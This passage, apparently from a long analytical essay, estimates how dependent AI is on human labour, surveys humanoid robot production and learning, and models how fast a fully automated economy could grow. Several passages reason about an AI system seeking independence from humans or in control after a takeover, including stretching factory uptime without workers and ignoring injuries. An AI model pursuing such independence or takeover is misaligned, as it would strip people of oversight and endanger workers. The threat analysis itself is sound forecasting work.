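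Manufacturers have found before that they can automate too much. In the 1980s, managers at IBM imagined assembling products such as printers without people. *Working Without Workers* quotes one of them, Steve Ward, as saying that they came to realise "that to get the last person out cost a ton of money". The trade magazine Assembly reports that Elon Musk called excessive automation at Tesla a mistake after the company replaced robots with people at its Californian factory. Robots have improved considerably since then, so these examples are better evidence about costs than about what robots can do today.

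The cost of automating a task depends mostly on how often the task comes up. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot has to do 1,000 hours of work to pay for itself, which takes six weeks if it works around the clock. If it is useful for only one task at a site, and that task takes a person 20 minutes a week, the same 1,000 hours would take about 58 years. A person can fill the rest of the week with other small jobs. A robot could do that too if it were versatile enough, which is the commercial case for humanoid robots.

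However, leaving a small task to workers can cost a firm more than their wages. Athena 3D, a printing company in Arizona, used to leave up to 16 printers idle overnight because nobody was there to change the plate on which each object is printed. Changing plates takes little labour, but the company doubled its output of parts once a robot arm did it, according to a FANUC case study in Machine Design. Firms therefore have a much stronger reason to automate a small task if expensive machines stand idle until somebody does it, and Lee's argument applies best to tasks that can wait until workers return.

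He also argues that the leftover tasks are spread out. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, and fell trees. If industry needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes at least four workers on 40-hour weeks, or about five allowing for holidays. An industry with 100,000 such sites would need half a million people, even if each had only ten minutes of work a day.

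This helps explain why Lee rejected Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Suppose AI now depends on the work of 50 million people, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions. Automating 95 per cent of that work would leave 2.5 million people, and automating 99 per cent would leave 500,000. To get down to 5,000, firms would have to automate 99.99 per cent. Cotra again expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining work. Lee thinks the number of people needed would be in the millions or more, though he admits he does not know.

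### Growing twentyfold with the same workers

Binder thinks production could still grow very fast if machines could not do the last few tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people whose other tasks had been automated could do the remaining ones.

Suppose people must still supply a share *s* of the original labour for each unit of output. A workforce of fixed size can then support 1/*s* times as much output as before. If *s* is 5 per cent, output can grow by a factor of 20, which is a little over four doublings. If *s* is 1 per cent, it can grow by a factor of 100. In a more modest real case, Xiaomi's factory, labour per phone fell to about a quarter of its previous level, so the 450 workers who used to make 300 phones an hour could make about 1,200.

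The calculation assumes that people can move to the jobs that remain, but an office worker in London cannot immediately repair a conveyor in the Pilbara. If robots took over 95 per cent of work in general but only half of power-line work, the existing line workers could support only twice as many lines, and further growth would have to wait until new recruits were trained. Such shortages would slow expansion in some trades for a few years but seem unlikely to stop it, because millions of people would be looking for work and these jobs would pay very well.

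High wages would also undermine Lee's reason for leaving the tasks to people. As output approached twenty times its original level, nearly everyone would be busy with the leftover tasks, and firms would compete for workers. If pay rose from $30 to $600 an hour, the robot that took 58 years to pay for itself would do so in under three. Binder similarly predicts that people would probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks by the time the economy had grown twentyfold.

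Until they did, growth would not make the machines less dependent on people. The number of people required is proportional to *s* times output. If automation cut the 50 million people today's AI depends on to 2.5 million and production then grew twentyfold, the industry would need 50 million people again.

### If the workers were gone

Binder and Lee can both be right because a small human share has very different effects on growth and on survival. Let *s* be the share of the original work that still needs people, and *H* the number of people still at work, as a fraction of the original workforce. Output can be at most *H*/*s* times its original level, however many machines there are. If *s* is 5 per cent and everyone is at work, output can reach 20 times its original level. If one person in twenty remained, output could equal the original level. If one in a hundred remained, it would fall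 to a fifth of that level, and with nobody left it would fall to zero.

So an AI system could lose most, but not all, of its human workers and still maintain an industry of today's size, if the survivors had the right skills and lived in the right places. But an economy that had grown twentyfold would need every worker, so losing half of them would halve production.

Output would not fall to zero at once, because some tasks can wait. The estimates below are rough inferences from the work people do at each site and assume that electricity and deliveries continue.

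| Site | What would probably stop it without people | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Pilbara mine | Nobody operates the excavators that load the trucks | Minutes to hours |
| Xiaomi's phone factory | Nobody loads components or takes away finished phones | Hours |
| Fabco-Air's machine tools | The bar magazines run out, or a tool breaks | A night to a few days |
| FANUC's machining plant | Raw metal runs out, or a fault persists after repeated attempts | Days, perhaps weeks |

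An AI system could extend these times by skipping visual inspection and accepting more defective parts, or by running the machines slowly to reduce wear. It might also fill warehouses with components while people were still there to load them.

The frequent tasks in the table would stop production soonest if nobody did them, but firms also have the most reason to automate them. A machine that loads components at Xiaomi's factory would work all day, and equipment makers are already developing excavators that dig without an operator. People are likely to keep doing rare repairs for much longer. A single machine may go years without needing one, but a large plant would have less time. If it had 1,000 machines and each needed a human repair once every three years on average, one would stop almost every day. After a year without repairs, about 28 per cent would have stopped, and the plant might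 fail much sooner if one of those was a machine that all the others relied on.

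## Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot of roughly human shape, designed to use existing tools, ladders and doorways. It could in principle take over the scattered repairs and odd jobs that firms now leave to people. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon such robots will be capable, durable and numerous enough to do so.

### Production and sales

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ by a factor of about three. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold worldwide (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). The market research firm Omdia put deliveries at 13,317 (All About Industries). Another research firm, Interact Analysis, estimates that factories made more than 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*).

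Much of the gap comes from differences in what each organisation counts. The federation includes only robots for industrial and professional service use. It leaves out consumer and military robots and counts medical ones separately, so a small robot bought for fun could appear in a shipment count but not in the federation's. To count as a humanoid, a robot must also look roughly human and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though it does not need legs. Interact Analysis counts robots when factories make them, and in a fast-growing industry many robots made late in one year reach customers in the next.

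Purchases by research laboratories explain less of the gap, because the federation counts them. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of the robots sold in 2025 went to research institutions, or to companies that wanted data to improve AI models. Some of the gap probably comes from uncertainty about how many robots were delivered. Omdia puts deliveries by the Chinese firm Unitree at 4,200, while Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) cites an Interact Analysis figure of more than 5,000.

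Far fewer humanoid robots do useful work than are made. Interact Analysis found that only roughly 2,000, or about 10 per cent, of the robots made worldwide in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials. Bieller said that carmakers, among the first to try humanoids, had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers in their plants.

Output rose sharply in 2026. The Chinese firm AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of the year, 44 per cent of the world total, according to research cited by Zhang (2026) in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That implies about 19,000 worldwide in six months, more than Omdia counted in all of 2025. Chinese firms made over 97 per cent of them. China expects to produce more than 100,000 in 2026, which would require making at least four times as many in the second half of the year as in the first.

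A rapid jump in humanoid robot production is conceivable. AgiBot took more than two years to make its first 5,000 robots and only six months to make the next 10,000, a company executive says in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). PrimeBOT, also Chinese, says it went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in the two weeks to 8 November. Both are company claims reported in state media. PrimeBOT sells companion robots for homes, shops and schools, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), so its growth is good evidence that Chinese factories can make robot parts in large numbers but little evidence that the robots could repair a pump. The AgiBot executive said the main obstacle to wider adoption was finding profitable uses, not manufacturing capacity.

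Prices vary with size and ability. According to Binder, Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to make a full-sized robot for $20,000. He argues that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if made in similar numbers. Robots made in small numbers cost far more. Kommersant's *IFR*, a Russian news report on the federation's count, cites April 2025 estimates of hundreds of thousands of dollars per robot.

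### Humanoids in factories

Humanoid robots made by the American company Figure spent 11 months at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they lifted sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. In November 2025 Figure reported that they had run for more than 1,250 hours, in ten-hour weekday shifts, and had loaded over 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars. The forearm failed most often, because it packs motors and moving cables into a small space where heat builds up. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

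BMW's target was for the robots to take 84 seconds per car and place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly. At that speed, 30,000 cars would take 700 hours, so the robots were apparently waiting, stopped or working slowly for over 40 per cent of their running time. In a ten-hour shift at the target speed, a robot would handle almost 1,300 parts and, with a 99 per cent success rate, misplace about 13. The job is also easy compared with factory maintenance, because the same parts arrive in the same place all day.

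In June 2026, AgiBot ran a shorter, more intensive trial in which eight robots loaded, unloaded and moved tablets on a production line in Nanchang, around the clock for six days. If all eight ran throughout, they worked about 1,150 robot-hours, nearly as many as Figure's robots did at BMW in 11 months. AgiBot says the robots positioned the tablets to within a millimetre and separated good ones from bad without a mistake. Setting up the first workstation took about four months, but copying it took only one or two weeks. That is encouraging for firms with many identical workstations, but it would help less with the scattered, unusual repairs that Lee has in mind, because each site would have to be set up from scratch.

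Kommersant mentions two other cases from company reports. Several of Figure's robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators stepping in, and a robot at the Chinese battery maker CATL replaced people in fitting connectors and succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. In all four cases the robots repeated a narrow task that engineers had chosen and prepared for them.

### Tesla's Optimus

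Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started making its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. The company called these its first production-quality robots in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) notes that Tesla did not give a price or say how many it had built.

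Tesla's Optimus production line could eventually make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the AI, the mechanical design and the reliability, so that a robot does not wear out after a month of use. One of the project's engineers said the hand and the custom gears were among the hardest parts. Musk agreed about the hand, saying that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant wear.

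Musk's earlier forecasts for Optimus were far too optimistic. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would build 10,000 that year, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek. His admissions of unsolved problems are more credible than his dates, because a company selling a robot has reason to play down its faults. On an earlier Tesla earnings call he dismissed rival demonstrations as pre-programmed or remotely controlled, and said that no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and published tests of learned control suggest the claim is too sweeping for robots in general.

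### How robots learn to move

Engineers used to program every movement of a robot in advance, which works only if each object is exactly where they planned for it to be. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". They output a short series of movements, often lasting about a second, and then repeat the process with new images. Developers usually begin with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can recognise a cup before it is trained to move one.

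Engineers use imitation learning to teach robots to move. People steer robots through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. Engineers then train a model to produce movements close to the recorded ones when given the same images. In the simplest version, training minimises the average of (*a* - *a*′)², where *a* is the movement the person made and *a*′ is the model's prediction.

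The main weakness of training a robot on recordings is that errors build up. If the robot's hand drifts slightly, its cameras show a scene that appears in none of the recordings, which makes another error more likely. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations. If it could always recover, it would make about ε*T* errors in a task of *T* steps, but in the worst case the number grows in proportion to ε*T*². Doubling the length of a task could then quadruple the errors.

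Developers reduce this problem by recording people as they correct a robot's mistakes, and by letting robots practise through reinforcement learning. Practice requires a good simulation or many real robots. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars but has no comparable fleet of humanoids. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks and to use the results in its next model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Many of the first robots it builds will therefore be used to collect data rather than to produce goods.

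### Tests in new homes and on longer tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested a model called Gemini Robotics on six long tasks for a pair of robot arms, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box. After extra training on these tasks, the robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts on average. Packing the lunch box took more than two minutes, and the robot succeeded every time.

That experiment used a familiar setting. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, tested how well learned control carries over to unfamiliar ones. Its π0.5 model, also from 2025, controlled a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers. The company trained the model partly on about 400 hours of recordings from roughly 100 homes, then put the robot in homes that were not in the training data and told it to put dishes in the sink, tidy away clothes or make a bed. The robot made mistakes, but it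 did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained there. This matters for self-sufficiency because nobody could record training data in every mine and substation.

Later that year Physical Intelligence added learning from practice. People corrected the robots' mistakes, and a second model learned to estimate which movements brought a task closer to completion, so that the model controlling the robots could favour them. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90 per cent on most tasks, though not on folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

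Results were much worse on a wider range of long tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated homes, teams had 10,000 recorded demonstrations of 50 household chores. The winning entry, which built on π0.5, scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Newer models may do considerably better, but the score shows how far performance can fall when a robot has to find its way around a house, remember what it has done and complete many steps.

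Whether a 90 per cent success rate is good enough depends on what happens when the robot fails. A robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and try again, and if attempts are independent, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 - 0.1³). Maintenance involves many steps that are difficult to undo, so a robot that fits the wrong seal in a chip-making machine may not get another attempt.

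### Whether control or hardware is the main limit

In her debate with Lee, Cotra asked whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" keep existing humanoids from being very useful. She leans towards brains, which she thinks were also the problem with self-driving cars. The answer affects how quickly robots could spread after a breakthrough in AI. If the bodies are already adequate, better software could make every existing robot useful within days, whereas better hands would require new designs, production lines and robots.

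Binder is more certain that hardware is not the obstacle. Factory robots have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Since the late 1940s, people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The student-built household robots that cook and vacuum by remote control are a cheap example. If a machine can do a job with a person steering it, its hardware is good enough for that job and only automatic control is missing.

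This is a strong argument for the jobs that people have actually done by remote control. But those jobs are a small selection, and people accepted slow work and expensive machines because nobody could safely or conveniently be there in person. Surgical robots cost over a million dollars, which would be far too much for a robot that replaces filters.

Binder's other example is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers that open and close with a cable. Amputees farm and weld with these hooks, and current robot hands are certainly better. Users do get some feedback from the hook, because they can feel the cable's tension through the harness and judge how hard the hook is gripping. But the example still shows that a very simple hand can do a lot when its user is skilled and patient.

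### Rodney Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes the best-known case against present humanoids in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He argues that people rely on touch whenever they handle things, and that videos of people working do not record it. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Developers trained earlier AI systems on large stores of recorded speech, pictures and text, but no similar store of touch data exists, and robots lack the sensors to collect one.

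He illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in about seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and needs about four times as long.

The experiment supports Brooks on speed, but the woman still lights the match. Robots that took four times as long as people might be useless to a firm that pays for expensive factory space. An AI system that wanted independence from humans could accept the delay for many repairs, though it would need about four times as many robots. It could not accept the delay for tasks with a time limit, such as catching a part before it falls.

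Collier also replied in the debate that robots might make up for a weaker sense of touch by combining pressure sensors with infrared or other sensors that human fingers lack. Self-driving cars similarly make up for weaker vision with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Results so far support part of this reply. The robots that fold laundry and assemble boxes mostly use cameras and simple grippers. Surgeons operated through robots for years with little or no sense of force, judging by sight how far tissue stretched. Sight helps much less when the hand hides the object, as when a mechanic reaches behind a pump to find a bolt.

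Firms could also change the task so that it needs less dexterity. Binder points out that engineers can mount a tool directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip one made for fingers. Lee himself granted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment, for instance with bigger knobs. Redesign is easy for new factories but slow for existing grids, mines and chemical plants, where an AI system would inherit millions of small bolts and awkward connectors.

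Cotra treated the quality of robot hands as an open question. She wanted to know whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million, which would mean that the obstacle was cost rather than knowledge, and to see a graph of how fast hands are improving. Tesla's difficulties partly support Brooks and Lee, because a well-funded company that intends to mass-produce a hand still hasn't settled on a design. But Musk also lists AI among the unsolved problems, so Tesla's experience does not show that hardware is the only limit, or even the larger one.

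Brooks has a separate worry about walking robots, which Lee also recalled. These robots stay upright by constantly correcting their balance, and they can hurt people when they fall, especially if they are large. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so its fall releases about 16 times the energy. This danger could keep large humanoids out of homes and shared workplaces for years, but it would matter very little to an AI system using them in a factory without people, or to one that was indifferent to injuries.

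### Batteries, wear and repairs

Lee is at least as concerned about endurance as about dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He compares matching the human body to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near making a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Copying some of the body's abilities might therefore require technology quite different from steel and plastic.

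Battery life seems the easiest of these problems to solve. A robot that works for two hours and charges for one can work 112 hours a week, nearly three times as long as a person on a 40-hour week. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH showed a humanoid that swaps its own battery in about three minutes, which would remove most of the charging time.

Wear is harder to avoid. Lee's example is a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. If another robot could replace the motor in five hours, and each robot worked 100 hours between failures, repairs would take only 5 per cent of the robots' working time. Parts would be the larger burden, since a population of 10 million such robots would need more than 500 million motors a year. Whether weekly breakdowns are tolerable therefore depends on the size of the population. Lee says that an AI system that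 needed only a thousand robot bodies could keep repairing or replacing ones that failed every week, but he thinks it would need tens of millions.

The best reply to Lee is that durability improves with ordinary engineering once enough machines are in use to reveal what breaks, as happened with Figure's forearm. An AI system could also treat fingers as consumables, as factories treat drill bits, and design the hand so that a robot could replace them quickly. Neither reply includes an estimate of how long the improvement would take. Six days on a tablet line or 1,250 hours at BMW is too little running time to reveal which parts fail after five years.

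### Starship and Waymo

Lee offers the delivery robots made by the company Starship as a warning. They are essentially boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and when he saw them at George Mason University in Virginia, they seemed to need no breakthrough. Starship has grown much larger since then, and said in October 2025 that it had about 2,700 robots, but they are still rare in most cities. Lee is not sure why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the human labour of maintaining them, and low profits.

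Low profits would be a poor reason to expect the same delay after a takeover, because an AI system that controlled factories and wanted to replace its human workers would not need the robots to make a profit on each job. Before a takeover, however, firms would decide how many robots to build, and Starship's example suggests that they may build few even when the technology works.

The driverless taxi company Waymo illustrates two separate delays. Lee said that ten years ago its software handled perhaps 99 per cent of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99 per cent, which proved very hard. The software now works, but Waymo still needs years to build vehicles and get regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless.

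The second delay may be shorter than Lee's account suggests. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was giving about 10,000 paid rides a week in August 2023. By April 2025 it was giving 250,000, so rides had doubled roughly every four months. Waymo could grow that quickly because carmakers already mass-produced the cars it used, whereas humanoid makers have to develop their own supply chains. On the other hand, a taxi that makes a serious mistake may kill somebody, so Waymo needed an extremely low error rate before it could expand. A robot in a fenced part of a factory could start work with a much higher error rate.

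Waymo's history also gives some support to Cotra's view that control is the main limit, since good cars existed long before software that could drive them. It gives equal support to Lee's view on timing, because that software took far longer to get right than enthusiasts expected.

### From thousands of robots to millions

Suppose that useful humanoids already existed and that their makers only had to produce more of them. Yearly output would have to double 9.6 times to grow from the 13,317 robots that Omdia counted in 2025 to 10 million, and 12.9 times to reach 100 million. If output doubled every year, it would pass these levels in about 2035 and 2038, and if it doubled every two years, in about 2044 and 2051.

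| Starting output | Target per year | Doublings | Years if output doubles yearly | Years if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (robots made in 2025 that went into real-world use) | 10 million | 12.3 | 12 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 100 million | 15.6 | 16 | 31 |
| 13,317 (deliveries in 2025) | 10 million | 9.6 | 10 | 19 |
| 13,317 | 100 million | 12.9 | 13 | 26 |
| 100,000 (Chinese forecast for 2026) | 10 million | 6.6 | 7 | 13 |
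| 100,000 | 100 million | 10.0 | 10 | 20 |

Targets of this size are a reasonable guess at what self-sufficiency might require. If AI depends on 50 million people working 40 hours a week, about 18 million robots could replace them, assuming each robot is available for 112 hours a week and works at human speed. At a quarter of human speed, it would take about 71 million.

The number of robots in use would reach 10 million somewhat before yearly output did, because earlier robots would still be working. When output doubles every year, all the robots ever made add up to about twice the latest year's production. If none wore out, there would be 10 million once output reached 5 million a year. If each lasted only a month, keeping 10 million in use would require output of 120 million a year. Poor durability would therefore add between four and five doublings, a serious delay but still shorter than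 the difference between Cotra's forecast and Lee's.

Recent growth has been faster than either assumed rate. Interact Analysis' tenfold increase in 2025 amounts to more than three doublings in one year. Bank of America expects slower growth, with 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, a doubling about every 13 months. At that pace, output would reach 10 million a year in about 2033 and 100 million in about 2037. The world's car industry makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, after more than a century of growth.

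Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to mass use, which fits these calculations quite well. If output starts at 100,000 robots a year and doubles every one to two years, it reaches 100 million a year in about 10 to 20 years. His total is much longer than Cotra's mainly because he does not think a working prototype exists yet.

Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extend the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows. If each doubling cut costs by 15 per cent, for example, ten doublings would cut them by about 80 per cent. But he thought nobody could predict in the same way when robots would become durable and easy to repair.

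Lee's warning sign was a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, and the boom of 2025 and 2026 comes close to that. So far, buyers have mostly wanted the robots for research, data collection, entertainment or companionship. Those markets might absorb hundreds of thousands of robots a year, and cheap companion robots might sell in the millions, but industrial firms will keep doubling their orders only if the robots do enough work to pay for themselves.

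## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

To grow, an automated economy would have to build more mines, steelworks, power stations and machine tools every year, as well as more robots. Two recent estimates that cover this whole system put the time needed to double physical production at about a year. Both assume that machines can already do all the work.

### Davidson and Hadshar's two routes to a year

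The simpler estimate comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who describe it as rough. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later than rapid growth in AI capability, because mental work is easier to automate. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, happens entirely on computers and leaves plenty of records for AI systems to learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect.

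They also expect physical growth to be slower, partly because AI technology improves faster than robots do. They estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that robots take perhaps one to four years to improve as much. Those ranges overlap, so this reason is fairly weak. Their stronger reason is that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as its training ends, while a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to build millions of robots. In the meantime, they think, AI systems could raise output by directing human workers.

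Davidson and Hadshar first estimate a doubling time by comparing the value of factories with the value of what those factories make. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it in new factories and machines, the stock doubles in about a year. Citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official accounts, they say that American manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital.

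The figures of $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion should both be in trillions. American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people, so $2.6 billion would be about $200 per worker per year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which also uses BEA data, puts all private equipment and buildings in the country at about $27 trillion. A manufacturing share of $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of that, which is believable, but $5.4 billion would be only 0.02 per cent. The error does not affect the estimate of about 2.1 years, which depends only on the ratio 5.4/2.6.

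This simple ratio ignores compounding, since new factories would start producing before the two years were up. An economy that grows continuously at a rate of *g* per year doubles in about 0.69/*g* years. Here *g* is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. Replacing worn-out equipment lengthens the doubling time to about 1.7 years if 7 per cent wears out annually.

Forethought shortens the two-year doubling time to one year or less, mainly because AI systems might manage factories much better than people do. Davidson and Hadshar think this could make doubling two to four times faster. They also expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace workers. The calculation leaves out the equipment that supplies manufacturers with electricity, ore and transport, which would also have to grow.

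Their second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

But robots could not double that quickly, because today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. If the owner normally spreads that cost over ten years, the price would have to include about ten times as much of it for the robot population to double every year. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then bring it back to about one because AI would make design and planning cheap. They sensibly put less weight on this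 route than on the first, because its result depends on several large corrections that happen to cancel.

They expect growth to speed up later, because costs usually fall as production rises. For the economy as a whole, they cite an estimate that costs halve after about three doublings of production. The first three doublings would take three years. If each halving of costs doubled the growth rate, the next three would take a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. Production would hit some physical limit within six years. This extrapolation is fragile because economists measured such cost reductions over decades in which research, education and trade also improved. Nobody knows how much of the reduction would still happen if production grew a thousandfold in a few years.

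### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

Binder fills the main gap in the first route by including all the supplying industries. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The aluminium column, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The American government surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the latest set covers 2017.

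The tables also show which purchases firms use up and which they keep as equipment. Binder combines the tables with official figures on how much equipment each of 398 industries holds and how fast it wears out. He can then apply the mathematician John von Neumann's result for the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

Let *x* be a list of how much each industry produces in a year. Three tables describe what that production requires:

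- *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a machine.
- *D* gives the goods needed to replace equipment that wears out.
- *K* gives the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs per unit of yearly output.

If people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, an economy growing at a rate *g* satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

The left side is the economy's total output, and the right side is what it uses up, what it needs for replacements, and what it adds to its equipment so that every industry can grow by the same proportion. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the largest *g* at which output can cover all three, and only one mix of industries can sustain it.

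### An economy with two industries

The formula is easier to follow with just two industries. One makes steel, and the other uses steel to make machines, including robots. Both use these machines as equipment. Suppose making a dollar's worth of machines takes 50 cents' worth of steel, a tenth of all machines wear out each year, and steelworks need twice as much equipment per dollar of output as machine factories do.

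| | Steelworks | Machine factories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Output per year | $50 million of steel | $100 million of machines | |
| Steel used up per year | none | $50 million | $50 million |
| Machines worn out per year | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The machine factories use all of the steel. Of the $100 million of new machines, $20 million replace worn-out ones and $80 million are additions. The stock of machines therefore grows at 80/200, or 0.4 per year, and doubles in about 1.7 years. If both industries share the new machines equally, they stay in balance and can keep growing at the same rate.

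With any other mix, the economy grows more slowly. If the steelworks had $150 million of the machines and the machine factories only $50 million, the economy would make $75 million of steel but could use only $25 million of it. The factories would make $50 million of machines, $20 million of which would be replacements, and growth would fall to 0.15 per year. A large economy with the wrong mix of industries therefore grows slowly at first, and today's economies have the wrong mix for this purpose.

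### Binder's results

In the central case of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the maximum growth rate is 0.788 per year, a doubling every ten or eleven months. This assumes that plants run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops. If plants run only the hours American plants do now, the maximum rate is 0.56 per year, a doubling every 15 months.

In an economy growing this fast, construction would account for about 20 per cent of output, compared with 5 per cent today, and machinery for 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent. Making robots would take only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. Robots take so little because Binder assumes they are cheap compared with the work they do. His $30,000 robot works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four full-time workers, who would cost $280,000 a year, and pays for itself in six weeks.

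If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth would fall by about 40 per cent, from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and each doubling would take 18 months. That is a larger effect than Binder suggests in writing that a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards. The tenfold case is also a rough guide to what would happen if robots were cheap but worked at a tenth of the assumed speed, since an industry would then need ten times as many.

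A robot's yearly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. Replacing a $30,000 robot every year would cost about a ninth as much as the four workers. But if it wore out after a month, which Tesla is trying to avoid with Optimus, replacements would cost $360,000 a year, more than the workers do. The result therefore depends on the endurance problems that worry Lee having been solved.

The next table adds further obstacles one at a time, using Binder's growth rates.

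| What the estimate includes | Growth per year at present hours | Doubling time | Growth per year around the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
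| Consumption by people | 0.23 | 36 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

Construction delays slow growth because half-built factories make nothing while the rest of the economy grows. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the money tied up in a two-year project could have more than doubled elsewhere. The table assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so a six-month delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Raising the average delay for buildings alone to two years would cut the central rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

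Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. Binder also gives a simpler figure of 20 months per doubling for an economy that reinvests half its output. Halving the central rate would give 21 months, so Binder's figure seems to leave out the delays and the costlier mining. Halving 0.59, the rate that includes them, gives about 28 months.

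An AI system in control might reinvest nearly everything, because it would have no reason of its own to provide clothes or holidays. But if it still needed human workers, it would have to feed and house them, along with the farmers, doctors and builders who supported them. Human rulers competing with one another would also have reason to reinvest heavily. In Binder's example, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 per year if they reinvested everything, but one of them reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces twice as much as the other.

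### Minerals, oil and coal

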